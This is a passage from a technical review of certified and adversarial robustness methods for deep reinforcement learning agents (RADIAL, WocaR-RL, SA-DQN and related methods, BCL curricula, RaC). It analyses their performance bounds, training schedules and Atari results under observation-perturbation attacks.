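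When a bad action lies inside the interval, this method's worst-case loss gives no gradient for moving the mean. For the action 0.3, the adversary can move the mean to exactly 0.3, where the density reaches its peak of 0.798, and moving either end of the interval slightly doesn't change this. The loss can still fall if σ rises, because a wider Gaussian has a lower peak. In the example, about 30% of sampled actions fall inside the interval, between 0.1 and 0.5. The ordinary loss still pushes the mean away from the bad ones, but it doesn't shrink the interval.

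When the choice of action hardly matters, the advantages are close to zero, so RADIAL-PPO's worst-case loss is small and, unlike the KL penalty, does little to discourage a change of action. But RADIAL-PPO depends on its advantage estimates, much as RADIAL-DQN depends on its Q-values, and may train the policy to keep an action under perturbation that the value network wrongly rates as good.

The worst-case probabilities also need not sum to 1. Suppose three actions have equal logits, each of which can move by 0.2, and only the first action has a positive advantage. RADIAL-PPO assigns it a probability of 0.251 and each of the other two 0.427, for a total of about 1.1. No perturbation could produce all three probabilities at once, so the loss overstates the effect of any real attack, but it is still a valid upper bound.

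RADIAL's other loss, which penalizes overlap between intervals, does not work for continuous actions. Oikarinen and colleagues do use it with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which, like PPO, trains a policy directly. In A3C, the loss uses the intervals of the logits and weights each overlap in proportion to how much more likely the policy is to choose the recorded action than the other one. If the policy currently gives two actions equal probability, the loss does little to prevent a perturbation from switching between them, even if one action is much better than the other.

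### WocaR-RL

Some states leave more room for error than others. A driver in the middle of a lane can survive a wrong turn of the wheel that would be disastrous at the edge of a cliff. WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the agent to prefer actions that lead to states that leave more room for error.

To do so, it learns a worst-case action value, Q_wc(s, a). This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and an adversary then perturbs its observations for the rest of the episode. The network that estimates it learns from the target

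r + γ × min over a′ of Q_wc(s′, a′)

where a′ ranges over the actions that the adversary could make the agent take in the next state s′. As in the update that Li and colleagues study, a harmless switch barely lowers the target, while a disastrous one lowers it a lot.

Output bounds can supply a set of actions guaranteed to include every action the adversary can force. Loose bounds add actions the adversary can't force, which can only lower the target. The calculation uses recorded transitions, so it doesn't require training an attacker or collecting games played under attack. The extra network adds some training time. In Andam and colleagues' runs of 2 million steps on simulated robots, training took 2.19 hours with the SA penalty, 2.40 with RADIAL-PPO and 2.49 with WocaR-RL.

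Andam and colleagues write the WocaR-RL loss as PPO's clipped loss with Q_wc in place of the advantage. It makes actions with high worst-case values more likely at the true observation. They show that subtracting the state's worst-case value, which turns Q_wc into a worst-case advantage, leaves the average gradient unchanged because the subtracted number is the same for every action. This holds only without clipping. For example, if two actions with worst-case values of 50 and 48 both come up in the data, the clipped loss with Q_wc raises the probability of each until its probability ratio reaches the clipping limit. With advantages of +1 and −1, it would raise only the probability of the better action.

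This loss does not directly prevent a perturbation from changing the current action. An agent might learn to drive in the middle of the lane when it sees the road correctly but still steer towards the cliff when the adversary shifts its observation.

### One theorem behind all three losses

Andam and colleagues derive a limit on the performance gap for each of the three methods. All three proofs start from a theorem by Achiam and colleagues that compares the returns of two policies, here the agent's policy π and the policy π_wc that it in effect follows under the worst attack. The theorem contains a function f of the state that one can choose freely, and it replaces the reward r with

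r + γ f(s′) − f(s)

Setting f to zero leaves the reward unchanged and gives the SA bound with the corrected constant α. If f is the value of the state without an attack, the expression averages to the advantage, and the theorem gives a bound for RADIAL:

gap ≤ −E[A(s, a)]/(1−γ) + 2γ A_max D/(1−γ)²

E is the average over states from unattacked play and actions from the attacked policy. A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and D is again the average total variation distance between π and π_wc.

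The term with the average advantage measures how bad the attacked agent's actions are if the attack stops after one step. Without clipping, RADIAL-PPO's loss is an upper bound on this quantity, apart from the factor 1/(1−γ). But the attacked agent gradually drifts into states that the unattacked agent never visits, and the training data contain little information about those states. The term with D accounts for this drift. The SA penalty is meant to lower D, which is a reason to add it to RADIAL-PPO.

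The bound does not show that SA-PPO needs RADIAL's loss in return, because the SA bound already limits the gap using D alone. It is usually not a tighter guarantee either, as the earlier example with the good and bad states illustrates. There γ was 0.99, and the attack made the agent quit with probability 0.01 on each step. Quitting either cost the agent one reward or trapped it in the bad state forever:

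| | Quitting costs one reward | Quitting is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss of return | 2 | 100.5 |
| SA bound | 200 | 200 |
| Advantage term of the RADIAL bound | 2 | 200 |
| Full RADIAL bound | 398 | 39,800 |
| RADIAL bound without the proof's last step | 6 | 596 |

Unlike the SA bound, the advantage term separates the two cases, and for the harmless mistake it equals the actual loss. The full RADIAL bound is far too high because the last step of the proof replaces an average with a maximum. Before that step, the drift term contains the average advantage of the attacked agent's actions in the worst state, which is −0.02 for the harmless mistake because the agent rarely quits. The last step replaces this average with the advantage of quitting, −2. Stopping one step earlier gives a bound of about 6 instead of 200.

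### A weaker case for WocaR-RL

For WocaR-RL, Andam and colleagues set f to minus the value of the state under attack and obtain

gap ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ) + 2αD

where A_wc is the worst-case advantage, and both the states and the actions now come from the unattacked policy. The bound has the same form as the one for RADIAL, and Andam and colleagues take it as a justification for combining WocaR-RL with the SA penalty.

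It proves less than it seems to. By a standard identity, which the paper itself uses elsewhere, E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ) is exactly the performance gap. The bound therefore amounts to

gap ≤ −gap + 2αD

and moving the gap to the left-hand side gives gap ≤ αD, which is the SA bound again. The WocaR term contributes nothing, and a policy that lowered this term by raising E[A_wc] would widen the gap.

WocaR-RL's actual loss avoids this problem because it uses the worst-case advantages of the previous policy. These stay fixed during an update, so the new policy can shift towards actions that do well under attack. Another inequality in the same paper fits this much better. It puts a lower limit on how much an update improves the return under attack:

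improvement ≥ E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ) − β D − γ β D′

Here A_wc is calculated for the previous policy, the states come from running that policy without an attack, and the actions come from the new policy. D is the average distance between the new policy with and without the attack, D′ is the average distance between the new and previous policies, and β is twice the largest worst-case advantage divided by (1−γ)².

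Apart from the clipping, WocaR-RL's loss trains the policy to raise E[A_wc]. The term with D accounts for the adversary's ability to change the chosen action, so better actions at the true observation help only if the agent still takes them under attack. This is a sound reason to combine WocaR-RL with the SA penalty. In Andam and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty raised the returns of both WocaR-RL and RADIAL-PPO under attack on all three robots.

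All three bounds on the gap need an extra term when the states come from the previous policy's play. The term is 2αD′ for the SA bound, 5αD′ for the WocaR bound, and D′ times the sum of α and the constant in front of D for the RADIAL bound. In the earlier example where the SA bound's term was 200, the WocaR bound's would be 500. Andam and colleagues leave these terms out of their training objectives and rely on PPO's clipping to keep successive policies close, partly because penalizing both kinds of distance could make the updates too conservative.

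## Schedules for the perturbation radius, the bounds and the penalty weight

The researcher sets two numbers in the SA losses, the perturbation radius ε and the penalty weight κ. The SA methods keep κ constant but raise ε gradually from zero to its target. When they train on bounds, they also change how they compute those bounds over time.

### Why training starts with a small radius

Output bounds can be enormous for a network that was not trained with them. For an ordinary PPO agent on Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues computed an upper bound of about 925,000 on the KL penalty at ε = 0.075, even with CROWN. At the smallest penalty weight they tried for SA-PPO, 0.003, this would add almost 2,800 to the loss. PPO's clipped objective usually stays around 1 or below, so the penalty would far outweigh the reward. If the bound shrank with the square of ε, the bound would be only about 0.07 at the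 radius of SA-PPO's first Humanoid update.

An agent can also avoid the penalty by ignoring its observations and acting the same way in every state. The ordinary loss discourages this if the agent already plays well, because its reward would drop, but an untrained agent has little reward to lose.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their schedules with training at the full radius from the start, so their results don't show which of these problems matters. The evidence about loose bounds comes from image classifiers, where early training on IBP often diverged. But loose bounds can't be the only reason for the schedules, because the SA methods also use them with gradient search, which doesn't compute bounds. The arguments about outweighed rewards and constant policies follow from the form of the loss, not from an experiment.

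### The schedules for ε

| | SA-DQN | SA-PPO | SA-DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without the penalty | 1.5 million steps | none | 1 million steps |
| Raising ε from 0 to its target | 4 million steps | first three quarters of the iterations | 0.5 million steps |
| Training at the target ε | 0.5 million steps | last quarter of the iterations | 0.5 million steps |
| Total | 6 million steps | 2 million steps (10 million on Humanoid) | 2 million steps |

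On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO raises ε linearly over the first 732 of its 976 iterations. SA-DQN also raises ε linearly, reaching half its target at step 3.5 million. The target is one brightness level, so until ε reaches it, SA-DQN trains against changes smaller than an 8-bit image can represent. SA-DQN spends only a twelfth of its training at the target radius.

Raising ε has much the same effect on SA-PPO as raising κ. If the mean action responds linearly to the observation, the KL penalty grows with the square of ε, so at half the target radius it is a quarter of its final size. If such a policy stayed fixed throughout the run, half of the total penalty would come from the last quarter of training.

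Even at ε = 0, SA-DQN's hinge loss applies its full gradient in every state where the best action leads by less than the margin c. Increasing ε slowly therefore can't protect early learning from this loss, but leaving the loss out for the first 1.5 million steps can. SA-DDPG also starts training without its penalty, although that penalty would be zero at ε = 0 anyway.

For SA-DQN on Road Runner, Zhang and colleagues also changed how often they refreshed the older copy of the network that DQN uses to compute its targets. They refreshed it every 32,000 steps rather than their usual 2,000, so it changed 125 times rather than 2,000 times while ε increased. They report that this improved convergence in their short training runs, which lasted 6 million frames, compared with 20 million in most DQN papers. Targets that change less often may help when the penalty is also moving the Q-values. The ordinary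 DQN agent kept the faster refresh, so any difference between the two agents on Road Runner reflects this change as well as the penalty.

### From backward bounds to intervals

While ε rises, the SA methods also shift from backward linear bounds towards IBP. They use the weighted average from CROWN-IBP:

bound = β × (backward bound) + (1 − β) × (IBP bound)

CROWN-IBP typically starts with β = 1 and lowers it to 0 as ε grows. The tighter backward bounds give the network time to adapt to interval bounds. Training also takes less compute at the end, since no backward bounds are needed once β is 0.

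In the small network from the section on bounds, the backward bound on Q₂ − Q₁ at the observation (1.0, 0.2) was −0.1 and the IBP bound was +0.1. Their weighted average is −0.05 at β = 0.75 and +0.05 at β = 0.25. Lowering β therefore raises the penalty on an unchanged network, and training has to narrow the network's intervals to reduce the penalty again.

Using the lower of the two bounds would be tighter and just as valid, but the IBP bound would not affect the weights while it was the higher one, so the network would not learn to narrow its intervals.

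Zhang and colleagues say only that their schedule is similar to CROWN-IBP's and don't give values for β. But they computed the certificates of their trained SA-PPO and SA-DDPG agents with IBP alone, which works well only for networks that have adapted to it.

### Why the penalty weights differ so much

Zhang and colleagues chose κ for each task from a short list:

| Method and tasks | Penalty weights tried |
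|---|---|
| SA-DQN, all four Atari games | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 |
| SA-PPO, all three robots | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 |
| SA-DDPG, InvertedPendulum and Reacher | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 |
| SA-DDPG, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d | 30, 100, 300, 1,000 |

The penalty weights κ of 1,000 in SA-DDPG and 0.01 in SA-DQN can't be compared directly as measures of strictness, because κ multiplies different quantities and competes with different losses in the two methods. In SA-DQN, the Huber loss limits the gradient from each Q-value error to 1, and the errors are often much smaller than that, so a κ of 0.01 is enough to affect training.

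SA-DDPG trains its policy to maximize the critic's estimate of the return, without rescaling the rewards. A Hopper agent that earns 3 per step has a discounted return of about 300. If moving its action by 0.05 could raise that return by 1%, or 3, the penalty weight κ would have to be about 60 for the penalty on that shift to match the gain. SA-PPO doesn't need such a large weight because PPO implementations usually rescale the advantages to a standard deviation of 1. Its penalty on a given shift is also larger when the policy's action distribution is narrow.

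The SA-DDPG weights also depend on the form of the penalty. The algorithm uses the distance between the two actions, but Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty in the accompanying text as the squared distance. A shift of 0.05 contributes 0.05 to the penalty if the distance is not squared and 0.0025 if it is, so the same κ would have very different effects.

They attribute the smaller weights for InvertedPendulum and Reacher to the low dimensionality of these tasks. Low dimensionality can't be the whole explanation, since observations in Reacher and Hopper both have 11 coordinates. But Reacher's rewards are much smaller than Hopper's. An ordinary DDPG agent scores about −4 per episode on Reacher and about 3,300 on Hopper.

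### Raising the radius when the agent is ready

A fixed schedule raises ε regardless of how well the agent performs. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, made the increase depend on the agent's performance. Their method, BCL, trains agents either with RADIAL's loss or on adversarial examples, without the SA regularizer, and aims for radii of up to 25 brightness levels.

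BCL needs a starting agent that already withstands a small radius, and a list of radii that rises to the target in steps of 1/255. For training on adversarial examples, the starting agent is usually a RADIAL-DQN agent that can handle 3/255. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Train up to K copies of the best agent so far, each for 4.5 million frames, against the next radius.
2. Score each copy by its reward without an attack plus its average reward under attack at the current and the previous radius.
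3. Keep the copy with the highest score. If one passes a set threshold, the remaining runs are unnecessary, provided a minimum number is complete.
4. Attack this agent at larger radii. Continue with the next radius on the list, or skip ahead, at most to the smallest one that the agent can't yet withstand.

The score includes the reward without an attack because agents that played well unattacked tended to be more stable in later rounds. Within each run, the radius rises smoothly from the previous value to the new one, and in many of the experiments the weight on the ordinary loss also falls from 1 to 0.5.

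BCL finds adversarial examples by taking a single gradient step from a random point in the perturbation set. It searches for an observation at which the agent prefers actions that the older copy of the network rates poorly at the true state.

Wu and Vorobeychik compared BCL without skipping to two simpler ways of training on adversarial examples. One used a single radius throughout, and the other went through the list with one run per radius. The table gives scores at the largest radius tested in each game:

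| Game and radius | Single radius | Rising radius, one run each | BCL without skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 25/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| Bank Heist, 15/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 250.5 |
| Road Runner, 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 6,335 |

The Pong result was a large advance in 2022, when the best earlier agent could withstand perturbations of only 5/255. These scores are the lowest under four attacks, including one with 1,000 random starting points. Several attacks were needed because some RADIAL agents had gradients close to zero almost everywhere, which can make an ordinary gradient search fail.

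Increasing the radius gradually did help at smaller radii. At 5/255 on Road Runner, the agent trained with a rising radius, with one run per radius, scored 37,745, compared with 20,160 for the agent trained at a single radius. At 10/255 on Freeway, the scores were 22.0 and 0.0, respectively. But the agents with a rising radius also trained for many more frames, so the gain may come partly from the extra training.

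BCL had another advantage in the table because it started from RADIAL agents, while the simpler methods started from ordinary DQN agents. The experiments with RADIAL's loss are a fairer test of keeping the best of several runs, since all of those agents started from RADIAL-DQN. At 10/255, allowing up to three runs per radius instead of one raised the score from 9.7 to 33.4 on Freeway and from 59.5 to 1,223.5 on Bank Heist. On Pong, agents trained either way lost almost every point at 20/255. On Road Runner, training was stable enough that one run per radius was often enough.

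*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports that naive adversarial training is unstable or ineffective in most environments. BCL's results suggest that these problems are due more to how researchers raise the radius and choose among runs than to the adversarial examples.

Achieving this robustness without skipping took 66 training runs on Pong, or about 300 million frames, which is 50 times as many as SA-DQN uses. Skipping cut the average to 19.3 runs and hardly changed the result, though on Bank Heist at 15/255 the version with skipping scored 586.5, compared with 250.5 without it. Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that skipping keeps the agent from fitting too closely to small perturbations. They also conclude that it cuts training time by more than half in every game, but by their counts it saved 44% on Road Runner and 31% on Bank Heist.

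With PPO, training was steadier. On the two games they tried, FruitBot and Jumper, a single run per radius was enough.

### Learning the penalty weight

Andam and colleagues adjust the penalty weight instead of the radius. Their RaC methods (short for "robustness as a constraint") train at the full ε from the first step. The researcher no longer picks κ but a tolerance η, which is the largest share of its return that the agent may lose under attack. For η = 0.2, the limit is 20%. Each update then tries to solve

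maximize J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ η |J(π_k)|

where π_k is the current policy, π is the new one, and π_wc is the new policy under the worst attack.

A standard way to handle such a constraint is to subtract the violation from the objective, multiplied by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary SA training corresponds to keeping this multiplier fixed. RaC changes it after each batch of experience:

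κ ← max{0, κ + ν (C − η |J(π_k)|)}

Here C is an estimated upper bound on the performance gap and ν is a learning rate. The weight rises when the estimated gap exceeds the tolerance and falls when it doesn't. (Andam and colleagues write λ for this weight.)

RaC-SA takes C from the SA bound, and RaC-Radial takes it from the RADIAL bound. A third version, RaC-Mono, replaces the tolerance with a requirement that the return under attack not fall from one update to the next. It raises κ whenever its estimated lower limit on the improvement is negative.

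### Balancing the two gradients

The SA bound is the average total variation distance D times the very large constant α. To keep α from dominating the update, RaC rescales the gradient of C to the same length as the gradient of the return. The policy then moves in the direction

∇J − κ b ∇C, with b = ‖∇J‖/‖∇C‖

In RaC-SA, α cancels out of this expression and affects only the update of κ. With κ = 0.5, the penalty's gradient has half the norm of the return's gradient, however large the bound is.

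RaC also caps κ, at no more than 1 in the experiments. Up to that value, the penalty can slow or stop a small step towards a higher return but can't reverse it, because the penalty's gradient can at most cancel the gradient of the return. In SA-PPO at full radius, by contrast, the penalty could outweigh the reward signal.

This may be why RaC works without a schedule for ε. Training did not collapse on any of the three robots tested, so increasing ε gradually isn't always necessary. RaC might have done better with such a schedule, but Andam and colleagues don't report any runs that used one. The rescaling takes extra computation, and RaC-SA took about 19 minutes longer than ordinary SA training.

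### What remains of the guarantee

The simplified constraint that RaC uses in practice does not guarantee that the gap stays within the tolerance, because it leaves out the term for the distance D′ between successive policies. For RaC-SA, a policy that meets this constraint may have a gap as large as η |J(π_k)| + 2αD′. RaC also estimates α from the largest reward in the latest batch of experience, and larger rewards may exist elsewhere.

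At the same time, the simplified constraint is much stricter than η suggests. No return can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, so RaC-SA can meet its constraint only if

D ≤ η(1 − γ)/2

With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, D must be at most 0.001. RaC estimates D from the KL divergence through Pinsker's inequality, so this limit allows perturbations to move the mean action by only about 0.2% of the policy's standard deviation.

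Suppose the largest reward is 5, the agent's discounted return is 300 and D is 0.01. Then α is 100,000 and C is 1,000, but the tolerance allows a gap of only 60. With ν = 0.0001, one of the values in the search, κ rises by 0.094 per update and reaches its cap of 1 after 11 updates. The cap, rather than the tolerance, then determines the weight for most of training. Andam and colleagues plot returns during training but not κ, so it is unclear how often this happened.

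The cap and the learning rate need tuning too. Andam and colleagues tried four values of each, or 16 combinations, before varying η. For ordinary SA training, they tried four fixed weights from 0.001 to 0.1, along with other settings. The largest, 0.1, is a tenth of the largest weight Zhang and colleagues tried for SA-PPO. If the two implementations scale the penalty the same way, a larger fixed weight might have narrowed any gap between SA training and RaC-SA.

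## Results on Atari games

The experiments in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* cover four Atari games and use a perturbation radius of one brightness level (1/255). Pong is a table-tennis game that ends when one side reaches 21 points. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road as often as possible before time runs out. In Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze and robs banks. In Road Runner, a bird collects seeds while a coyote chases it.

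### Training and attack

Every agent trained for 6 million frames. Because training clips the rewards, the agents learn to score often rather than aim for the most valuable targets. The published scores are in the games' own points, without clipping.

The agents receive one frame at a time instead of the usual four. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Plain DQN still wins every point, so it doesn't seem to need the ball's direction.

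The agents also use prioritized replay, which samples transitions with large errors from memory more often. SA-DQN computes its penalty on the same batches, so it also penalizes the states in these transitions more often.

In the tests, PGD perturbs the agent's observations in 10 steps of a tenth of a brightness level each. It treats the Q-values as classifier scores and the agent's preferred action a\* as the correct label, and adjusts the observations to increase the cross-entropy loss. The attack succeeds if the agent takes any action other than a\*, whether or not that action is harmful.

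The perturbation that raises the cross-entropy most may not change the action. Suppose a\* has a Q-value of 1.0 and there are two other actions. If a perturbation raises both of their Q-values to 0.9, the cross-entropy is 1.03 and the agent still takes a\*. If another raises one to 1.01 and leaves the other at −5, the agent switches, but the cross-entropy is only 0.70. The attack would select the first perturbation. This matters more in games with many actions, such as Bank Heist and Road Runner, which have 18.

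### Scores and certification rates

The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, along with the share of steps at which the agent's action is certified.

| | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain DQN**, no attack | 21.0 | 34.0 | 1,308.4 | 45,534 |
| 10-step PGD | −21.0 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 0 |
| Certification rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Adversarial training**, no attack | 10.1 | 25.4 | 1,126.0 | 22,944 |
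| 10-step PGD | −21.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 14 |
| Certification rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SA-DQN with PGD**, no attack | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,245.2 | 34,032 |
| 10-step PGD | 21.0 | 23.7 | 1,006.0 | 20,402 |
| Certification rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SA-DQN with bounds**, no attack | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,235.4 | 44,638 |
| 10-step PGD | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,232.4 | 44,732 |
| 50-step PGD | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,234.6 | 44,678 |
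| Certification rate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |

The attack leaves plain DQN with 4% of its score on Bank Heist and nothing on the other games. Adversarial training, with attacks on half of the training frames, lowers the unattacked score in every game and gives almost no protection. On Bank Heist, the adversarially trained agent does even worse under attack than plain DQN. But this is a simple form of adversarial training, and Wu and Vorobeychik later got much better results from adversarial examples with their curriculum.

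Under attack, SA-DQN trained with PGD keeps its full score on Pong but loses 19% on Bank Heist, 30% on Freeway and 40% on Road Runner. The version trained on bounds loses nothing measurable in any game. Its Road Runner score is slightly higher under attack than without one, which is just chance. Road Runner scores vary by about 8,000 points between episodes, so a true loss of a few percent could go unnoticed even with 50 episodes.

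In the released code, the two versions also weight and limit the penalty differently, which could explain some of the advantage of training on bounds.

Training on bounds most clearly lowers the score without an attack on Freeway. The agent trained this way crosses the road 30 times in every episode, attacked or not, while plain DQN scores 34 without an attack and zero under one. The agent trained on bounds therefore has the higher average score only if an adversary attacks more than about 12% of the episodes. Against the PGD version, which scores 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 with one, the break-even point is about 38%.

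The variation between episodes doesn't show how much the results depend on the training run. A NeurIPS reviewer complained about this, and Zhang and colleagues replied with box plots from at least five runs per setting, noting that DQN training takes a lot of compute. The published table still reports only the variation between episodes.

### The comparison with imitation learning

Zhang and colleagues also compare their agents with RS-DQN, the method by Fischer and colleagues in which a student network imitates a Q-network:

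| RS-DQN | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.73 | 32.93 | 238.66 | 12,106.67 |
| 4-step PGD | 18.13 | 32.53 | 190.67 | 5,753.33 |

Under attack, SA-DQN with bounds scores more than six times as high as RS-DQN on Bank Heist and almost eight times as high on Road Runner. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to training the agent directly instead of in two steps.

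Much of the difference arose simply because SA-DQN started from a much stronger training setup. Without an attack, the standard DQN that Fischer and colleagues trained scored only about a sixth as much on Bank Heist as the one in the SA experiments, and a fifth as much on Road Runner. Their student networks had to learn from Q-networks of this kind.

The share of its score that each agent keeps under attack is a fairer measure. RS-DQN keeps 92% on Pong, 99% on Freeway, 80% on Bank Heist and 48% on Road Runner. SA-DQN with PGD keeps 100%, 70%, 81% and 60% on the same games. The two methods are about equally good on Bank Heist, and RS-DQN is clearly better on Freeway, although RS-DQN faced a weaker attack. SA-DQN with bounds keeps essentially all of its score in all four games, so its advantage doesn't depend on the stronger starting point.

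### What a missing certificate means

The PGD-trained agent wins every point in Pong under attack, yet its certification rate is zero. The bounds computed for a network that wasn't trained on them are usually too loose to prove anything, so a rate of zero doesn't mean that an adversary can change the agent's actions.

On Road Runner, the bounds leave 52.5% of the bound-trained agent's steps without a certificate, but PGD doesn't lower its score. There are several possible reasons for this:

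- The bounds are too loose, and no allowed perturbation changes the action.
- The action can change, but only to one that is about as good. Many of the 18 joystick moves may have nearly the same effect at a given moment.
- A harmful change is possible, but PGD doesn't find it.

The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Knowing how often PGD changes the action at uncertified steps would help. Loose bounds or a weak attack would be the likely explanation if it rarely does, but if it often does, the changes must be mostly harmless. The number of actions can't fully explain the low rate, because Bank Heist has just as many and a rate of 98.4%.

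The 50-step attack adds the most information on Road Runner. At a certified time step, the proof covers every attack within the perturbation set, however many iterations the attack uses. On Pong and Freeway, a longer attack could do no further damage. Zhang and colleagues did not run the 50-step attack on the PGD-trained agents, which have no certificates and had already lost reward under the shorter attack.

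### From certified actions to a certified score

If the agent's action is certified at every frame of an episode, an attack within the certified limit cannot change the total reward. Zhang and colleagues report certificates for every frame in their Pong tests, so the agent is certain to win those episodes 21–0 against any adversary that can change each pixel by at most one brightness level.

The printed rate of 1.000 for Freeway is rounded to three decimals, so up to one step in 2,000 could lack a certificate. The guarantee would then not hold for some episodes.

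The guarantee also covers only the starting conditions tested. Each game starts from a random initial state, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to check every one. They compare this to image classification, where researchers can certify the images in a test set but not every possible image. However, if 50 randomly started episodes are all fully certified, we can be 95% confident that at least 94% of starting conditions lead to a fully certified episode.

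If some steps lack a certificate, finding the worst possible score requires trying every action the adversary might be able to force at those steps. With n such steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ sequences to play through. The paper misprints this as nᵐ, which changes the count greatly.

Consider an episode of 1,000 steps with two possible actions at every uncertified step:

| | Uncertified steps | Correct count, 2ⁿ | Count as printed, n² |
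|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, rate 0.984 | 16 | 65,536 | 256 |
| Road Runner, rate 0.475 | 525 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 275,625 |

Road Runner is far from feasible, although it looks feasible with enough computers under the printed formula. Bank Heist might be manageable with two possible actions per step, but the count rises to 43 million with three.

Even mⁿ is only a rough guide, because a forced action can lead to states with more or fewer uncertified steps. Some sequences also reach the same game state, so a search has to continue from that state only once.

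Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a shortcut called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. It runs a single episode and, at each step, takes the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds can't rule out. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the episode rather than exponentially.

The result is an estimate, not a guarantee. It can be too pessimistic, because loose bounds include actions that the adversary can't force, or too optimistic, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst episode. In Bank Heist, for example, a small detour may not reduce the reward immediately but may take the car to a corner where the next forced action is fatal.

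### Adversaries that plan ahead

PGD has the same weakness, since it tries to change the current action without considering what happens later. A stronger adversary would plan.

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the strongest adversary against a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. To keep the adversary within the perturbation set, they assign any observation outside it a reward so low that the adversary never benefits from choosing it. Standard theory then guarantees that a best adversary exists and that it doesn't need to act randomly.

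One can train an attacker with the same kind of algorithm that trained the agent. This is difficult on Atari because the attacker has to set thousands of pixels at every step. The attacker could instead learn only which action to force at each step and use gradient search to choose the pixels.

The certification rates limit what such an attacker could achieve. It cannot change any action in the fully certified Pong episodes, however strong its method. On Bank Heist, it might be able to change the action at only 1.6% of the steps in a normal episode, though a single changed action could lead to states where more steps are vulnerable. On Road Runner, about half the steps are uncertified, so the score of 44,678 under 50-step PGD is much weaker evidence of robustness than the score of 21 on Pong. None of the PGD-trained agents' scores is backed by a proof.

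### Larger perturbations

The SA-DQN agents of 2020 were trained for a perturbation radius of one brightness level, and later work soon used larger radii. Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL agents withstand perturbations up to five times as strong and outperform earlier agents at those strengths. This is weak evidence about which loss is better, because SA-DQN's penalty was never computed at those radii. A fair test would train both methods for the same radius.

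Results for RADIAL-DQN on two of the games show how much depends on the loss's safety margin. The margin is a fraction of the difference between two actions' Q-values, 0.5 by default. The table gives scores under PGD attacks of increasing radius:

| Game and margin | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, 0.25 | 1,347.5 | 1,214.5 | 1,257 | 1,113.5 |
| Bank Heist, 0.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
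| Bank Heist, 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| Road Runner, 0.25 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 10,795 | 11,220 |
| Road Runner, 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| Road Runner, 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

At 1/255, RADIAL-DQN with the default margin scores about the same as SA-DQN with bounds on Road Runner and 9% more on Bank Heist. At 5/255, it keeps 88% of its unattacked score on Bank Heist and 54% on Road Runner.

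With a margin of 0.75, the attacks have no effect, but the agent plays badly, earning about a ninth of the default agent's score on Road Runner. The margin determines how narrow the intervals must be. Suppose two actions' Q-values differ by 1 and both intervals extend equally far above and below them. The penalty vanishes only if the intervals extend at most 0.375 in each direction with a margin of 0.25, 0.25 with the default margin, and 0.125 with a margin of 0.75. The strictest setting seems to leave the network too little freedom to respond to the game.

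The low scores on Road Runner with a margin of 0.25 are harder to explain. This setting is less strict than the default, yet without an attack the agent scores less than half as much as it does with the default. Variation between training runs may be part of the reason, so small differences in this table aren't very reliable.

PGD attacks may also overstate these agents' robustness, since the gradients of some RADIAL agents are close to zero almost everywhere. The scores from 2020 and 2021 show how the methods developed, but Wu and Vorobeychik had achieved much greater robustness on these games by 2022.

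### The Q-values of the other actions

An agent can play well and resist attacks even if its Q-values are wrong, as long as the best action has the highest Q-value. Two studies suggest that robust training distorts Q-values.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the Q-values of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN with the discounted reward the agents later collected. During an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward, and by more than RADIAL-DQN did. This would be expected if the hinge loss pushes up the value of the preferred action and the error then spreads through the training targets. But the comparison did not include plain DQN, which is also known to overestimate returns, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the hinge loss.

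The other study, *Inaccuracy of State Action Value Function for Non Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021), compared ordinary and adversarially trained agents on several Atari games. The ordinary agents' Q-values were more accurate for the actions they ranked below their first choice.

SA-DQN's penalty could produce this kind of error, since it can make an almost equally good action look much worse than it is.

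This doesn't matter while the agent can take its first choice, but it does if something blocks that action and the agent has to take its second choice. It also affects Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which uses the Q-values to decide which forced action would hurt the agent most. If Korkmaz's finding applies to the agent under test, the method may pick a fairly harmless action and overlook a disastrous one.

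### Changes outside the perturbation set

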